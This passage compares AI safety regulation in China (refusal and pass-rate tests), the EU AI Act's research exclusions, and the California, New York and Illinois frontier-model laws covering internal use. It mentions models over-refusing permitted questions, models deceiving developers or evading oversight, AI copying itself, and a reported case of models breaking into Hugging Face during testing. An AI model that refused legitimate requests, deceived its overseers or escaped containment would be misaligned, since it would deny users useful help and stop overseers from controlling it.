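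TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, later set numerical requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. Providers assess themselves against it and submit the results when they file their service with the authorities. A national standard with largely the same numbers, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

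Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
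| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or counselling | 20 |

The provider then builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and tests the model on random samples.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could produce any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
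| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a model is tested on 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. To pass, it must refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second. It refuses 291 (97%) of the first set and 24 (8%) of the second, so it fails the second limit. The developer retrains it to be less cautious. Wrong refusals fall to 12 (4%), but correct refusals also fall, to 279 (93%), so the model now fails the first limit. To pass both, it has to get better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

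The test is less strict than it looks. The provider writes the questions and may grade the answers itself. With a sample of 300 questions, a model that wrongly refuses 6% of questions in the long run would still pass by chance just over a quarter of the time. Under TC260-003, a provider that misses a target can explain why and describe its plan to meet it, and the service is then reported as "partially" meeting the requirements. The 2025 standard, which the State Administration for Market Regulation issued as a recommended standard, keeps the 90% rule in the main text but puts the refusal limits in an appendix marked "for reference". Still, a provider that wants the authorities to accept its filing has good reason to meet them.

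The Chinese rule's 90% pass rate applies to the model's original output, before any other processing. A filter that catches bad answers before they reach the user therefore doesn't help the model pass, and the score mostly reflects the model's training. This makes the threshold less lenient than it looks beside AILuminate's top grade, which allows under 0.1% violations.

Providers have a separate duty to maintain guardrails. They must check users' messages with tools such as keyword lists and classifiers, employ enough people to monitor the service, and act against users who keep entering forbidden content. TC260-003 set the threshold for action at three such messages in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider choose and announce its own.

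Research is exempt, but a laboratory that hopes to release its model has to consider the rules before launch, because they cover training data. Providers may not train on any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They also need records of how they collected their data, and consent for the personal information in it. A laboratory that trained a model purely for research and kept no such records might have to retrain it before offering it to the public.

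### Safety and political control in one test

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated TC260's document, notes that other countries widely recognise some of the risks, such as bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. It describes the rules on China's political system and history as specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

Even the first group mixes the two aims. Its bans on inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the "national image" and undermining national unity are political control. It also bans promoting terrorism and violence, which most services elsewhere try to prevent too. "False and harmful information" could cover a fake cancer cure or a report that embarrasses an official, depending on who decides what is false.

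The limit on wrong refusals also serves both aims. A model should answer questions about health, age and gender, where too many refusals would make it less useful. It should also answer questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so it can't pass by avoiding politics, and its answers must not harm the national image. TC260-003 also required providers to guide models towards "positive" content.

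The dangers that Anthropic's classifiers target get much less attention. None of the 31 listed risks explicitly mentions help with weapons, although the entries on terrorism and harm to health could cover some of it. TC260-003 did direct providers to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass rate for any of these.

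### When the EU's research exclusions end

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes research in two ways. The Act does not cover models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as long as that remains their only purpose. It also does not cover research, testing and development of other models and systems before they go on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary of this year's changes to the Act, lists no changes to these exclusions.

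A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there as part of a commercial activity, even for free. If the Act had applied in 2022, OpenAI could hardly have avoided it by calling ChatGPT, a free public service, a "research preview". The Act's preamble lists direct download as a way of placing a model on the market, so publishing weights can also end the research exclusion.

The Act is less clear about internal use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act covers providers who put AI *systems* into service, which can include a developer's own use. It covers providers of general-purpose *models*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, only when they place those models on the market. Under the preamble, a developer's own model is exempt from the duties if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential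 to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased agent that summarises staff meetings would probably be exempt, but one that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might not be.

Once a general-purpose model is on the market, its provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them with adversarial methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished. Unlike China's rules, the Act sets no pass rate.

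The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the changes as a broad pause.

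Enforcement has become stronger since 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to frontier models, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit of that size will probably have to rely heavily on developers' own tests.

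The Omnibus also added something close to a legal requirement for guardrails. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to Legal 500, a provider can break the ban even if it didn't design its system for this purpose, provided that such output is reasonably foreseeable, people can reproduce it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A company that deploys the system is liable only if it uses the system to make such material. An image generator without these safeguards could therefore be lawful to study in a laboratory but unlawful to sell, though other laws on such images still apply to researchers.

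### American laws that reach into the laboratory

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

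The law defines catastrophic risk to include harm from a model's development, storage and use, even without a public release. The plan must cover internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around its developer's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its protections before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

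New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose nearly the same duties. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law kept the summaries on internal use. The table's other details on Illinois come from the bill's text and law firms' summaries of the signed Act.

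| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Plan must cover internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries of internal risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Exemption for university research | None specific | Yes | None specific |

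All three laws still treat release differently. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys the model, and a large developer must include its risk assessments. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment, and the Illinois bill also excludes access given mainly for research. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing this report.

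Lawmakers also removed the assessments of internal use from SB 53's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. There is a reasonable case for this, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its monitoring could help someone repeat it, but it leaves state staff as almost the only readers outside the company.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the bill, an auditor checks compliance with the whole section that contains the internal-use duties, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. These audits could help, but the auditor would be checking whether the company followed its own plan, and a company can comply more easily if its plan is weak.

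The incident rules define a critical incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The break-in at Hugging Face may therefore have fallen outside the definition, even though it harmed another company.

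The rules also leave a gap for well-funded companies with little revenue. A start-up could train a frontier model with its investors' money and use it only in-house. If its revenue were below $500 million, it would have to report critical incidents but would not need to have a plan or send summaries on internal use.

### Should research be exempt?

The EU and New York both exempt some research. According to the AI Act's preamble, the Act's exclusions exist because the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Exemptions also allow research on helpful-only models, which would fail China's 95% refusal requirement by design.

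California's legislators put more weight on what a model can do. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they warn that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities unless companies develop them carefully, and they call for due care in development and deployment. Steven Adler and the UK's AI Security Institute have also warned of risks that arise before a model is released. OpenAI, which the California law covers, has called for safety documents during the training of frontier models.

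For the most capable models, the second position is stronger. OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, and a law that exempts all testing before release would not have covered how it ran the test. An exemption for academics and small laboratories is much easier to defend, because their models can seldom do as much damage. For a frontier laboratory, the rules should deal mainly with containment and monitoring. The three state laws move in this direction, but they set no minimum standard for containment and let each company write its own.

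The laws also use the amount of computing in training as a rough stand-in for capability. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then many covered models may be unremarkable, while better training methods could produce a dangerous model below that threshold. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

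Testing a model directly for dangerous abilities would be more accurate than measuring the computing used to train it, but a developer can run such a test only after building the model. The developer can estimate the computing before training starts, early enough to prepare the laboratory.
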